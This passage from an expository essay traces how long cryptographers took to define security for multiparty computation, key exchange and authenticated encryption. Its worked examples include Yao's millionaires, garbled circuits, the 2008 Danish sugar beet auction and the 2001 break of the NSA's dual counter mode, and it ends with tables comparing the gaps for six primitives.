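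The other reading is that key exchange is a censored case, in which no definition has been accepted yet and only a minimum gap is known. In encryption, adaptive chosen-ciphertext security includes the protection given by earlier definitions, but the leading key-exchange models each miss attacks that another covers. Authors also still have to choose a model and justify it. Canetti and Krawczyk defended their general approach in 2001, and Brzuska and colleagues were still arguing over how to identify a partner in 2024. If acceptance means that people use a definition without defending it, key exchange still had no accepted definition 48 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

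Both readings are correct. Key exchange had its first rigorous definition after 17 years, but in 2024, after 48 years, it still had no accepted one. Those 48 years count as a delay only if the whole subject should have one definition. If key exchange is really a family of tasks, a single accepted definition may never arrive.

| Starting event | Closing event | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie–Hellman, 1976 | First definition, 1993 | 17 |
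| Needham–Schroeder, 1978 | First definition, 1993 | 15 |
| Public release of Kerberos, 1989 | First definition, 1993 | 4 |
| Public release of Kerberos, 1989 | Definition for its three-party setting, 1995 | 6 |
| SSL in browsers, about 1995 | First definition, 1993 | About −2 |
| Diffie–Hellman, 1976 | Accepted definition, none by 2024 | More than 48 |

The negative figure for SSL is misleading, because the 1993 definition covered only parties who already shared a key, and a browser usually shares no key with a website on its first visit.

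## Secure multiparty computation

In secure multiparty computation, several people each hold a private input and want to compute a function of all the inputs without anyone learning more than the result. Yao introduced the problem in *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) with the example of two millionaires who want to find out which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. His other examples included secret voting, haggling over a house without revealing one's strategy, and searching a database without its owner learning the query. The adversary here is one or more of the participants, rather than an outsider as in encryption and signatures.

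Some special cases are older. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman's protocol for playing poker by telephone circulated in 1979 and appeared in print in 1981. In 1986 Yao presented a general method for two parties who follow their instructions, and in 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave one for any number of parties, some of whom may cheat.

### The millionaires with a toy key

Yao's 1982 solution needs a public function that only Alice can undo. The toy RSA key from the encryption section can provide one, with n = 33, public exponent 3 and secret exponent 7. Suppose each fortune is between 1 and 4 million, and Alice has 2 million and Bob has 3 million.

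1. Bob picks a random number, 5, and encrypts it with Alice's key to get 26. He subtracts 2, which is one less than his fortune, and sends her 24.
2. Alice decrypts 24, 25, 26 and 27, one number for each possible fortune, and gets 18, 31, 5 and 3. Bob's 5 is in third place, but she can't tell which of the four is his.
3. Alice picks a prime, 11, and keeps only the remainders after division by it: 7, 9, 5 and 3. Because she has 2 million, she leaves the first two alone and adds 1 to the rest. She sends Bob the prime and the list 7, 9, 6, 4.
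4. Bob looks at the third number. It would be 5 if Alice had at least 3 million. It is 6, so he is richer, and he tells her so.

Bob knows only one of Alice's original numbers, so with a key of realistic size he can't tell whether she raised the other three. Without the remainders, Bob could encrypt each number on the list and see whether it had changed. Yao pointed out that Bob can still lie in the last step, and stated that other protocols prevent this.

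### Correct and secret but not secure

Yao's 1982 paper already contains a mathematical definition of security, with separate parts for privacy and cheating. The privacy part assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that all pairs of inputs are equally likely beforehand. Afterwards, every value of Bob's input that fits the result should seem about equally likely to Alice, even if she does a reasonable amount of further calculation, and the same goes for Bob. In the part on cheating, Yao counts Alice as successful only if her behaviour fits no possible input and Bob doesn't notice, because no protocol can stop her from acting as if she had a different input.

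Micali and Rogaway (1991), in *Secure Computation*, objected to treating privacy and correctness as separate requirements. Canetti (2000), in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, illustrated the problem with a protocol in which Alice and Bob each hold one bit and want to know whether their bits differ. Alice sends her bit to Bob, who announces 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they are not.

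This protocol reveals nothing that the result wouldn't reveal anyway, because anyone who knows the result and one of the bits can work out the other. It is also correct, in the sense that whatever Bob announces is the right result for some bit he could have held, and it passes Yao's 1982 test for the same reason. But Bob controls the outcome. If Alice sends 1 and he wants the result to be 0, he announces 0, as if his own bit were 1. Micali and Rogaway give the example of an election in which dishonest voters vote as a block against whichever candidate a particular honest voter chose, without finding out which candidate that was.

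Canetti gives another example in a tutorial for Rajsbaum's *ACM SIGACT News Distributed Computing Column 23*. Two people want a random string. One of them picks a random string s, applies a scrambling function f that is hard to reverse, and sends r = f(s), which both take as the result. Neither person had a secret input, both followed their instructions, and r is perfectly random. But one of them knows s and the other can't compute it, which could be disastrous if they later use r in another protocol.

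### The ideal process

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had suggested a better approach in 1987, although Canetti describes their version as very informal. Imagine that the participants could hand their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, who does the computing for them. A protocol is secure if whatever an attacker achieves against it could also be achieved against the trusted party. In Canetti's 2000 definition, this ideal process runs as follows:

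1. The adversary sees the inputs of the dishonest parties and may replace them.
2. All parties give their inputs to the trusted party, who computes the function f and gives each party its output.
3. Each honest party reports the output it received. The adversary reports anything it can compute from what it has seen.

In the real process, the parties run the protocol π instead, and the adversary decides what the dishonest ones send. Let REAL(A, x) be the list of all the reports, including the adversary's, when an adversary A attacks π on inputs x, and let IDEAL(S, x) be the corresponding list when an adversary S takes part in the ideal process. The protocol is secure if for every polynomial-time A there is a polynomial-time S such that, for all inputs x and every polynomial-time distinguisher D,

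|Pr[D outputs 1 on REAL(A, x)] − Pr[D outputs 1 on IDEAL(S, x)]| ≤ ε(k),

where k is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and ε is negligible. S has the same role as the simulator in a zero-knowledge proof. The definition also lets both adversaries start with any information gathered from earlier protocols.

Secrecy follows because S has to produce a convincing report from the little it sees in the ideal process. Correctness follows because the honest parties' reports also have to match. The definition compares whole lists of reports, so a protocol has to satisfy both requirements together, not just each one separately.

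The one-bit protocol fails this test. In the ideal process, Bob must hand over a bit before he learns anything about Alice's, so if her bit is random, the result is 0 at most half the time. In the real protocol, he can make the result 0 every time. The random-string protocol fails because S receives r from the trusted party and would have to report a matching s, which would require inverting f.

The definition allows anything that could happen with a trusted party. A millionaire can still lie about his fortune, and both people in the one-bit example learn each other's bits. When half or more of the parties are dishonest, the ideal process must also let the adversary stop the computation early, because protocols can't in general prevent that.

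### Competing definitions

Micali and Rogaway wrote in 1991 that cryptographers had successfully defined several other primitives, but that nobody had proposed a satisfactory definition of a secure protocol. They thought protocols were harder to define because the definition has to describe several interacting algorithms, some of them built to disrupt the others. Clarifying the intuitive idea of a secure protocol took them two years.

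Their definition was one of several from 1990 and 1991. Goldwasser and Leonid Levin listed the powers that no protocol can take away from an adversary, such as changing the dishonest parties' inputs without seeing the honest ones. They called a protocol robust if no adversary could do more than an adversary with only those powers. Robustness doesn't depend on which function the parties are computing, so correctness had to be checked separately, against adversaries with only those powers.

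Micali and Rogaway instead required that each party's effective input and output be computable from the messages it exchanged. Canetti considers this too strict because it rules out the trivial protocol in which each party computes its output alone, without sending any messages. It also rules out a protocol in which the sender passes on a bit by simply sending it over a private channel.

Donald Beaver defined security by comparing protocols directly. In his definition, one protocol is at least as secure as another if an interface can turn any attack on the first into an attack on the second. A protocol is secure if it is at least as secure as using a trusted party. Canetti's approach is close to Beaver's, but it also requires the simulator S to be about as efficient as the adversary it imitates.

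The most important thing Canetti dropped was the rule, used by Beaver and by Micali and Rogaway, that the simulator could run the adversary only once, from beginning to end. When the simulator for the two-graph proof guesses wrong, it resets the verifier, so this rule largely kept zero-knowledge proofs out of protocols meant to be secure against adversaries with limited computing power.

Composition lets a designer write a large protocol as if a trusted party did parts of the work, then replace the trusted party with smaller secure protocols. Canetti proved that this works without the restriction, which cryptographers had believed was necessary, as long as only one of the smaller protocols runs at a time. His was the first composition theorem under any definition for adversaries with limited computing power.

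Canetti also wrote that cryptographers had made great advances in constructing protocols, but that their understanding of what makes a protocol secure "progresses more slowly". Most of the well-known constructions he listed had never been rigorously proved secure. He made an exception for the 1987 construction by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, which Goldreich had proved secure in detail in 1998.

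### Protocols that run at the same time

Some natural protocols satisfy Canetti's 2000 definition but fail when an attacker coordinates two copies running at once. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti 2001) addresses this by giving a larger role to the environment, an algorithm that represents everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and their users. The environment chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange information with the adversary at any moment. At the end, it guesses whether it interacted with the real protocol or the ideal process. A protocol is universally composable if for every adversary there is a simulator that leaves every environment with only a negligible advantage over random guessing. Such a protocol stays secure when run alongside any number of others, a guarantee that users of a session key also need.

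This guarantee makes security harder to prove. The simulator has to respond to the environment throughout the run and cannot reset it, so it can't take back anything it has already sent. This brought back a form of the ban on resetting that Canetti had lifted, and much of the traditional method for proving protocols secure stopped working. The model is also more complicated, because it has to specify which algorithm runs when, which algorithms can write to which others, and how to limit the running time of a whole system.

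Canetti has revised those details repeatedly. The framework first appeared in December 2000 under another title, and major versions followed in 2001, 2005, 2013 and 2018. The 2018 version keeps the overall approach but notes that "many important details have changed", and its appendix explains the main differences from 2013. The 2018 version also names eleven later frameworks with similar aims, several of which influenced the revisions. Cryptographers largely agree on comparing a protocol with a trusted party, but not on one exact model for protocols that run together.

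### Garbled circuits

Many protocols don't need such a strong guarantee. The simplest useful definition covers semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Lindell and Pinkas used this definition in *A Proof of Security of Yao's Protocol for Two-Party Computation* (2006) to give what they believed was the first explicit published proof that Yao's 1986 method is secure. The first version of their proof dates from 2004, 18 years after the method.

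The method uses garbled circuits. Suppose each millionaire's fortune is a single bit, 0 for modest and 1 for large, and they want to know whether Alice has at least as much as Bob. The answer is no only if Alice's bit is 0 and Bob's is 1. Alice makes up six random keys: A₀ and A₁ for her bit, B₀ and B₁ for Bob's, and C₀ (no) and C₁ (yes) for the answer. She encrypts C₀ under A₀ and B₁ together, and C₁ under each of the other three pairs of A and B keys. Then she shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to Bob.

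Alice also sends the key for her own bit. Bob can't learn the bit from it because both of her keys look random. He gets the key for his bit through oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets him receive one of two keys without Alice learning which. Bob's two keys open exactly one of the four ciphertexts. He looks up the meaning of the key inside in a list from Alice, then tells her the answer. For a larger function, Alice garbles a whole circuit of such gates. The key Bob gets from one gate helps him open the next, so he never learns the values in between.

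Alice can't simply send Bob both of his keys. If his bit is 0, the answer is always yes, so he should learn nothing about her fortune. But with both keys, he could also run the circuit as if his bit were 1 and learn her bit from the answer.

Lindell and Pinkas's definition requires a simulator for each party that, given only that party's input and output, produces something indistinguishable from what the party sees. If the function involves no randomness, it's enough to check this and correctness separately for semi-honest parties, though not for cheating ones. Separate checks aren't enough for random functions, as the protocol with s and r shows. A simulator checked on its own could make up a new pair that looks right but doesn't match the r that the parties actually output.

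In 2012, 26 years after Yao's method, Bellare, Viet Tung Hoang and Rogaway published a definition of what a garbled circuit guarantees. Designers who use the circuit for another purpose need such a definition because a proof for the whole protocol doesn't establish what the circuit guarantees there.

### An auction for sugar beets

The best candidate for a first deployment is a sugar beet auction held in Denmark on 14 January 2008. Danisco, the country's only sugar producer, bought beets from several thousand farmers under contracts that the farmers could trade. The EU had cut its support for sugar beets, and the industry needed a national auction to move contracts to the farms where growing beets paid best. Each bidder stated how much they would buy or sell at every possible price, and these bids determined the price at which supply matched demand.

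*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) explains that farmers didn't want Danisco to see their bids, because that could weaken their position in contract negotiations. Danisco would not let the farmers' association run the auction alone, because some contracts served as security for farmers' debts to the company. So Danisco, the association and the research project that built the system each ran a server, and the three servers together acted as the auctioneer.

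The system splits each number into shares, which are points on a line whose intercept is that number. To share a bid of 7, the bidder picks a random slope, for example 4, and gives the three servers one value each of 7 + 4t at t = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Another bidder shares 2 as 2 + 3t, which gives 5, 8 and 11. Each server adds its two shares, and the sums 16, 23 and 30 lie on the line 9 + 7t. Any two servers can recover the total, 9, from their sums, although no server has seen either bid. The real system did this arithmetic modulo a 65-bit prime so that a single share revealed nothing. Comparing supply with demand required a more complex protocol.

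According to *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* in ERCIM News, the auction had 1,200 bidders, the computation took about half an hour, and production rights for around 25,000 tons were traded. Bogetoft and colleagues, who were describing their own system, believed the auction was the first large-scale practical use of secure multiparty computation, though smaller uses may have come earlier.

The designers specified the servers' task as an ideal process and cited universal composability as one way to make this exact. They knowingly chose semi-honest security over the stronger definitions available by then, because the organisations mainly wanted to avoid holding sensitive data and did not seriously suspect one another of sabotage. The designers also judged that attacks by bidders were too unlikely to justify the extra computation.

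### Which definition to count

Yao published a definition with his first protocols in 1982, so counting it would make the gap zero. However, Canetti says Yao's early papers describe security only intuitively, while Micali and Rogaway praise their detail but reject the definition. The 1982 definition of encryption was also incomplete, but it worked for the eavesdroppers it was meant to cover. Yao's definition was meant to cover cheating parties, yet it accepts a protocol in which one party dictates the result.

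A better date is 1990, when Goldwasser and Levin presented their definition and Micali and Rogaway circulated a draft of theirs. Canetti's synthesis, *Security and Composition of Multi-party Cryptographic Protocols*, appeared online in June 1998, two years before the journal version. The ideal-process definition became accepted roughly between 2000 and 2006, the year Lindell and Pinkas described as standard a definition that blends privacy with correctness.

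| Starting event | Closing event | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mental poker, 1979 | General definitions, 1990 | 11 |
| Yao's protocols, 1982 | Yao's own definition, 1982 | 0 |
| Yao's protocols, 1982 | General definitions, 1990 | 8 |
| Goldreich–Micali–Wigderson, 1987 | General definitions, 1990 | 3 |
| Yao's protocols, 1982 | Canetti's synthesis, 1998 | 16 |
| Yao's protocols, 1982 | Acceptance of the ideal-process definition, 2000–2006 | 18–24 |
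| Yao's two-party method, 1986 | Definition of garbled circuits, 2012 | 26 |
| Danish auction, 2008 | General definitions, 1990 | −18 |
| Danish auction, 2008 | Acceptance of the ideal-process definition, 2000–2006 | −8 to −2 |

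## Authenticated encryption

People who share a secret key usually want to prevent anyone else from reading their messages and from altering or forging them. Authenticated encryption provides both protections with one shared key. It had no published definition until 2000, although cryptographers had already defined each protection separately.

Encryption alone doesn't prevent forgery. Many schemes use the key to generate a pad of random-looking bits, and encrypt a message by flipping its bits wherever the pad has a 1. With the pad 1011, Alice encrypts 0110 as 1101. An attacker who intercepts 1101 and correctly guesses her message can work out the pad, use it to encrypt 0011 as 1000, and send that to Bob. Katz and Yung (2001), in *Unforgeable Encryption and Chosen Ciphertext Secure Modes of Operation*, pointed out that forgery was possible in all the original DES modes, which are methods for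 encrypting messages longer than one block. In these modes, any string of the right length decrypts to something, so an attacker can always get Bob to accept a message, even if it's gibberish.

### Early attempts

To detect tampering with little extra computation, designers attached a checksum to the message and encrypted both, hoping that the checksum would no longer match if someone altered the ciphertext. Robert Jueneman, Stephen Matyas and Carl Meyer described checksums for this purpose in 1983. Many later schemes of this type turned out to be insecure.

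Version 4 of Kerberos tried something similar with a mode called PCBC, in which damage to one block was supposed to spread to the end of the message, where the recipient would notice it. Write ⊕ for comparing two strings bit by bit and recording a 1 wherever they differ. If P₁, P₂, … are the message blocks and E is the block cipher, the ciphertext blocks are

C_i = E(P_i ⊕ P_{i−1} ⊕ C_{i−1}).

To decrypt a block, the recipient needs P_{i−1} ⊕ C_{i−1} from the block before. This value combines one term from each earlier ciphertext block using ⊕, so the order of those blocks doesn't affect it. If an attacker swaps two neighbouring ciphertext blocks, those two decrypt to garbage, but every later block decrypts correctly, so a check at the end of the message passes. John Kohl described this problem in 1989, and version 5 of Kerberos dropped the mode.

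The most defensible date for first deployment is 1989, when Kerberos was released publicly. Its designers chose the PCBC encryption mode to detect tampering, and people outside research relied on Kerberos. Banks or armies may have combined encryption with checksums earlier. SSL and SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, followed around 1995. The first IPsec standards, for protecting internet traffic in general, came out the same year, but they let users encrypt without authenticating. A 1998 revision put encryption and authentication into one format.

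### Two contests

Rogaway's 2004 essay uses the form of the definition that he and his colleagues introduced in 2001. An encryption algorithm takes a key K, a message M and a nonce N, and produces a ciphertext τ bits longer than the message. The nonce is a value, such as a counter, that the sender never uses twice with the same key. The decryption algorithm takes K, N and a ciphertext, and returns either a message or the symbol ⊥, which means "reject".

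An adversary may enter either of two contests. In the privacy contest it chooses nonces and messages, never repeating a nonce, and plays one of two games:

- Game 1: it receives the real ciphertexts, under a random secret key.
- Game 0: it receives random strings of the same lengths.

An adversary's advantage measures how well it tells the two games apart. This definition is stronger than indistinguishability because it requires ciphertexts to look like random bits.

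In the forgery contest, the adversary always receives real ciphertexts, again may not repeat a nonce in its requests, and finally outputs a nonce N and a ciphertext C. It wins if decrypting C with N doesn't return ⊥ and it never received C in answer to a request with N. Its score is its probability of winning. As with signatures, a forgery counts even if the message is meaningless. A scheme is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible score in either contest.

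Katz and Yung proved that privacy and unforgeability together protect against an attacker who can obtain decryptions. Suppose an attacker has advantage at most ε in the privacy game and forges with probability at most δ. If it can also request q decryptions, its advantage is at most ε + qδ. The decryptions hardly help because nearly every ciphertext the attacker makes up is rejected. With a billion requests and δ = 2^−100, they add about 2^−70 to the attacker's advantage.

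The first definitions came from three papers in 2000. Katz and Yung presented theirs in April. In May, Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, distinguished two kinds of forgery: getting the recipient to accept a new message, and getting the recipient to accept any new ciphertext, even one that decrypts to an old message. They presented their paper in December, at the same conference where Bellare and Rogaway presented the third paper.

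### Three ways to combine

An obvious way to get both properties is to combine a secure encryption scheme with a secure message authentication code (MAC), which computes a tag from a message and a second key. Bellare and Namprempre compared three ways of doing this and asked which are secure with any secure encryption scheme and any secure MAC.

| Method | What the sender transmits | Always private? | Always stops new ciphertexts? | Typical use |
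|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt-and-MAC | The encrypted message, and a tag on the message | No | No | SSH |
| MAC-then-encrypt | The message and its tag, encrypted together | Yes | No | SSL |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | The encrypted message, and a tag on the ciphertext | Yes | Yes | IPsec |

The "yes" for new ciphertexts in the last row assumes that nobody can make a second valid tag for a string that already has one.

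Encrypt-and-MAC can fail to keep messages private because a MAC only has to prevent forgery, and most MACs are deterministic, so they always give the same message the same tag. Suppose a client sends her broker one encrypted order a day with an unencrypted 128-bit tag. If she sends "hold" on Monday and Tuesday, the encrypted parts differ but the tags match, and an eavesdropper learns that the two orders were the same. In the privacy contest, the adversary asks for "hold" under two different nonces and outputs 1 if the last 128 bits of the two answers match. They always match in Game 1, and they match with probability 2^−128 in Game 0. The adversary's advantage is therefore 1 − 2^−128, which is almost 1, however good the encryption is. SSH avoids this particular failure by computing the tag over a packet counter as well as the message.

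MAC-then-encrypt hides the tag but doesn't stop an attacker from making new valid ciphertexts. For example, a secure encryption scheme stays private if we add a bit to each ciphertext that decryption ignores, but an attacker can flip that bit to make a new ciphertext that the recipient accepts. Here the recipient only gets an old message, but the same weakness was more serious in SSL and TLS, where the tag didn't cover the padding. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay used it for a padding attack similar to Bleichenbacher's, and in 2013 researchers revived the attack by timing the server's replies.

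Encrypt-then-MAC came to be known as the combination that always works. In 2014, Rogaway, Shrimpton and Namprempre reopened the question in *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, because the 2000 result assumed encryption that makes its own random choices, whereas many real schemes take a nonce or starting value from outside. They found that an international standard had got encrypt-then-MAC wrong. The tag did not cover the starting value, so an attacker could change that value and alter the beginning of the message.

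### Why the definition came so late

Cryptographers had most of what they needed to define authenticated encryption well before 2000. The definition of unforgeability dates from 1984, Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway adapted it to tags in 1994, and the standard definition of privacy for shared keys followed in 1997. Rogaway's main explanation for the delay is that "nobody noticed there was anything that needed to be defined". People who wanted both privacy and authenticity encrypted and authenticated their messages, and it didn't occur to them that the combination might fail. Without a definition of what the combined scheme should achieve, they also couldn't tell whether it had failed.

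The claim that nobody noticed is too strong, by Rogaway's own account. His *OCB*, a web page from the early 2000s about one of his authenticated-encryption modes, mentions that he and Bellare based their 2000 definition on "an old manuscript of ours", so at least two people had seen the need and left the work unpublished. The page suggests that the delay was also partly because there were few trained cryptographers and many of them worked on questions far from practice. It also says that many people, including well-known security specialists, wrongly believed that ordinary encryption already guaranteed authenticity, perhaps with some redundancy added to the message.

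Katz and Yung blamed the habit of judging shared-key encryption by the standards of public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so a valid ciphertext doesn't show who sent it, and a security definition for that setting doesn't need to cover forgery. With a shared key, the recipient naturally takes a valid ciphertext as a sign that the other keyholder sent it. Their explanation fits the history well, since the 1997 definition was adapted from the public-key one.

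According to all these explanations, the delay came from a lack of attention rather than from mathematical difficulty. In 2012 Rogaway went further and wrote that the version with headers, which dates from 2002, could have come ten or even twenty years sooner if theorists had studied what practitioners were trying to do. Ten years is plausible, but twenty would put it in 1982, before anyone had defined unforgeability.

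### The NSA's dual counter mode

Rogaway's favourite evidence for the value of the definition comes from the summer of 2001, when NIST was collecting modes for its new cipher, AES. The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) submitted dual counter mode, which was meant to provide privacy and authenticity with little more computation than privacy alone. Rogaway wrote in 2004 that he broke it "in less than a day", though in 2012 he remembered it as "within a couple of hours".

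His attack on privacy is short. The mode disguises each block P with a secret offset y, before and after applying the cipher, so that the ciphertext block is E(P ⊕ y) ⊕ y. The offsets depend on the nonce and a secret number. When that number is even, which it is half the time, changing the nonce from 0 to 1 changes the first offset from y to y ⊕ 2. The adversary asks for two encryptions:

- Under nonce 0, a first block of 0 becomes E(y) ⊕ y.
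- Under nonce 1, a first block of 2 becomes E(2 ⊕ y ⊕ 2) ⊕ y ⊕ 2, which is E(y) ⊕ y ⊕ 2.

The two results differ by 2, whereas two random blocks would differ by 2 with probability 2^−128. An adversary that checks for this difference has an advantage of about ½. A second attack recovers the secret number for about one key in sixteen, after which forging is easy.

Other people's records support this account. Barreto (2001), in *NSA's new mode of operation broken in less than 24 hours*, reported the break on 2 August and said the mode had taken 18 months to develop. Emails forwarded by Wagner, Barreto and Shea (2001) include Rogaway's write-up of 4 August and the abstract, dated 5 August, of an analysis by Pompiliu Donescu, Virgil Gligor and David Wagner. Their analysis found the mode insecure for both secrecy and integrity. On 9 August the NSA withdrew the mode and commended the four cryptographers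 who had analysed it.

It is less certain that the definition made the difference. Rogaway thinks he succeeded because he understood the definition and that the NSA's designers must not have. In his write-up, he tests the mode against the customary definitions of privacy and authenticity. But he also notes that the mode was identical to Charanjit Jutla's IAPM except for two changes. Rogaway had built his own mode, OCB, on IAPM, and his colleagues had found bugs in his early attempts. Few people were better prepared to spot a bad change to that design, even without a definition.

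He also had an interest in the outcome. NIST was considering OCB at the same time, and the NSA had offered its mode because it wanted one that could be used without a licence, unlike OCB. This is a reason for caution about the lesson he draws from the break, but not for doubting the break itself, which others reproduced.

In 2004 Rogaway published OCB2, a second version of OCB, with a proof of security, and an international standard included it in 2009. The 2023 version of Rogaway's *OCB* warns readers not to use OCB2, because Akiko Inoue and three colleagues found a major bug, which they published in full in 2020. Rogaway understood the definition of security as well as anyone but still made the error. Other experts missed it for more than a decade, though once it was found, the definition made it clear what the error was.

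### Headers and standards

Practitioners quickly found that the first definitions did not cover data sent unencrypted alongside a message. A network packet, for example, has a header with the sender's address, which routers must be able to read but nobody should be able to change. Burt Kaliski of the company RSA raised the problem with Rogaway, who published a definition in 2002 that adds the header, or associated data, as another input. Encryption leaves the header readable, but an adversary now also wins the forgery contest by getting the recipient to accept an old ciphertext with a different header. Cryptographers call this authenticated encryption with associated data, or AEAD. Rogaway argued in 2012 that without it, designers of network protocols had to invent their own cryptography to protect headers.

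Adoption was fast. NIST's *Proposed Modes* shows that CCM, by Russ Housley, Doug Whiting and Niels Ferguson, was up for consideration by June 2002. That year Jakob Jonsson, who had not helped to write the definitions, proved CCM secure in the new sense. NIST recommended CCM in 2004. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2006) was a draft of NIST's recommendation of a faster mode, GCM, and the final version followed in 2007. CCM became the usual way to encrypt WiFi traffic. In January 2008 an internet standard set a common interface for AEAD schemes, with a key, a nonce, a header and a message as inputs, and from then on protocol designers could take the definition for granted. We therefore date acceptance to 2002–2008. TLS 1.2 allowed AEAD schemes in 2008, and TLS 1.3 required them in August 2018.

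### What the definition left out

The definition gives no guarantee if a nonce repeats, which happens in real systems. Repeating a nonce in a scheme based on a pad repeats the pad, and in GCM a single repeat can also reveal the key that protects the tags. NIST acknowledged in its notes on public comments that unique nonces were critically important. Rogaway's early web page had said there was no formal basis for calling one mode's failure worse than another's, but in 2006 he and Thomas Shrimpton supplied one. Under their definition, if a nonce repeats, the attacker learns only whether the sender has encrypted the same message with the same header and nonce before. They were studying how to encrypt keys without a nonce, for which NIST already had a scheme but no definition.

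The forgery contest also assumes that decryption reveals nothing about a ciphertext it rejects. A small device may not have the memory to hold a long message until it has checked the tag, so it may release the decrypted text as it goes. In 2014 Elena Andreeva and colleagues defined security for this case. In 2018 researchers showed that some email programs displayed decrypted text that had failed its integrity check, which helped attackers extract the contents of encrypted mail.

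A third omission is that the two contests don't rule out dishonestly chosen keys that let one ciphertext decrypt successfully under two of them. Such a ciphertext is easy to make with GCM. In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues used this against Facebook's system for reporting abuse in encrypted messages. A sender could show the recipient an abusive picture that the recipient couldn't report, because the reported ciphertext decrypted to a harmless one. Schemes with key commitment prevent this by tying each ciphertext to a single key. Cryptographers have since proposed several versions of this requirement, which differ in whether they also tie the ciphertext to the nonce and header.

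Standards bodies are still working on these problems. In August 2025 NIST published a standard for small devices that uses Ascon, an authenticated-encryption scheme, and it was also revising its GCM recommendation. In 2024 it proposed a larger project, the accordion, a cipher that scrambles a message of any length as if it were a single block. Any tampering garbles the whole decrypted message, so if the sender adds some redundancy before encrypting, the recipient can detect the tampering because the redundancy is gone. Bellare and Rogaway analysed this method in their 2000 paper. The method can limit the damage from repeated nonces and early release of decrypted text, though key commitment needs extra care.

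As with signatures, designers add these requirements to the basic definition rather than replacing it, so the closing dates don't change. The starting date matters more. The 11 years from Kerberos to the first definition best measure how long the public relied on such tools without one. Measuring from SSL shortens the gap to about five years, but ignores Kerberos, which was already in wide use.

| Starting event | Closing event | Gap in years |
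|---|---|---|
| Encrypted checksums, 1983 | First definitions, 2000 | 17 |
| Public release of Kerberos, 1989 | First definitions, 2000 | 11 |
| Public release of Kerberos, 1989 | Definition with associated data, 2002 | 13 |
| Public release of Kerberos, 1989 | Acceptance, 2002–2008 | 13–19 |
| SSL and SSH, about 1995 | First definitions, 2000 | About 5 |
| Combined format in IPsec, 1998 | First definitions, 2000 | 2 |
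| SSL, about 1995 | TLS 1.3 allows only AEAD, 2018 | About 23 |

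## The six gaps compared

Cryptographers wrote a rigorous definition of each of the six primitives within 17 years of its first published scheme. They took much longer to agree on a definition, and by 2024 they still had not agreed on one for key exchange.

| Primitive | Problem stated | First scheme | First deployment | First rigorous definition | Accepted definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 1976 | 1977 | 1987 | 1982 | 1998–2004 |
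| Digital signatures | 1976 | 1977 | 1989 | 1984 | 1988–1994 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 1985 | 2016 | 1985 | 1990–2001 |
| Key exchange | 1976 | 1976 | 1989 | 1993 | None by 2024 |
| Multiparty computation | 1982 | 1982 | 2008 | 1990 | 2000–2006 |
| Authenticated encryption | By 1983 | 1983 | 1989 | 2000 | 2002–2008 |

The accepted definition of secure encryption here is adaptive chosen-ciphertext security. The first date for authenticated encryption is uncertain, because the designers of encrypted checksums did not yet treat combining encryption with authentication as a separate task.

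| Primitive | First scheme to first definition | First scheme to acceptance | First deployment to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 5 | 21–27 | 11–17 |
| Digital signatures | 7 | 11–17 | −1 to 5 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 0 | 5–16 | −26 to −15 |
| Key exchange | 17 | More than 48 | More than 35 |
| Multiparty computation | 8 | 18–24 | −8 to −2 |
| Authenticated encryption | 17 | 19–25 | 13–19 |
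| **Median** | 7.5 | 18.5–24.5 | 5–11 |
| **Range** | 0 to 17 | 5 to more than 48 | −26 to more than 35 |

In the last two columns, the lower median uses the earliest acceptance dates and the upper median uses the latest. Key exchange is a censored case, so we know only a minimum for its gap. This rules out an average but doesn't affect the medians, because that minimum already exceeds every other gap in its column.

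A first definition therefore typically took seven or eight years, and an accepted one took about two decades. The gaps counted from deployment vary so much that the median describes no primitive well. People used public-key encryption and authenticated encryption for more than a decade before cryptographers accepted a definition. Zero-knowledge proofs and multiparty computation had accepted definitions before their first substantial use, and signatures got theirs at about the time they reached the market.

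Even when a gap is negative, the first users may not have had a tool that met the definition. Certicom, a company that sells elliptic-curve cryptography, dates the first provably secure protocols efficient enough for real use to the mid-1990s. By then, Lotus had been selling products with RSA for years.

Changing the starting or closing event for one primitive at a time gives a median for first definitions of anywhere from 6 to 12.5 years. The median is 6 years if, for example, Yao's own 1982 definition counts as the first for multiparty computation. It is 12.5 years if the encryption gap covers symmetric encryption, from DES to the 1997 definition.

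The median for acceptance could also be lower, because semantic security is arguably the accepted definition of secure encryption. It is unlikely to have been accepted before October 1986, when *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) still compared three very different definitions. If it was accepted that year, when the three were proved equivalent, the gap for encryption falls to 9 years and the lower median to 14.5.

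### Complexity of the goal

More complex goals did not consistently take longer to define. Authenticated encryption and key exchange each took 17 years, although an adversary against authenticated encryption makes only one kind of request, while one against key exchange makes four, under rules about partners and freshness. Multiparty computation is also a complex goal, because the participants themselves may be the adversary, but its definition took only eight years.

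Complexity better explains how long cryptographers took to get from a first definition to a settled one. That took 2–8 years for authenticated encryption, 4–10 for signatures and 5–16 for zero-knowledge proofs, compared with 10–16 for multiparty computation and more than 31 for key exchange. Rogaway found from experience that "it is hard to get complex definitions exactly right", and that first attempts usually contain poor choices or errors. Encryption is an exception, since its first definition was fairly simple, but 16–22 years passed before the chosen-ciphertext version won acceptance, partly because engineers doubted that the attacks were realistic.

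### Whether anyone noticed a need

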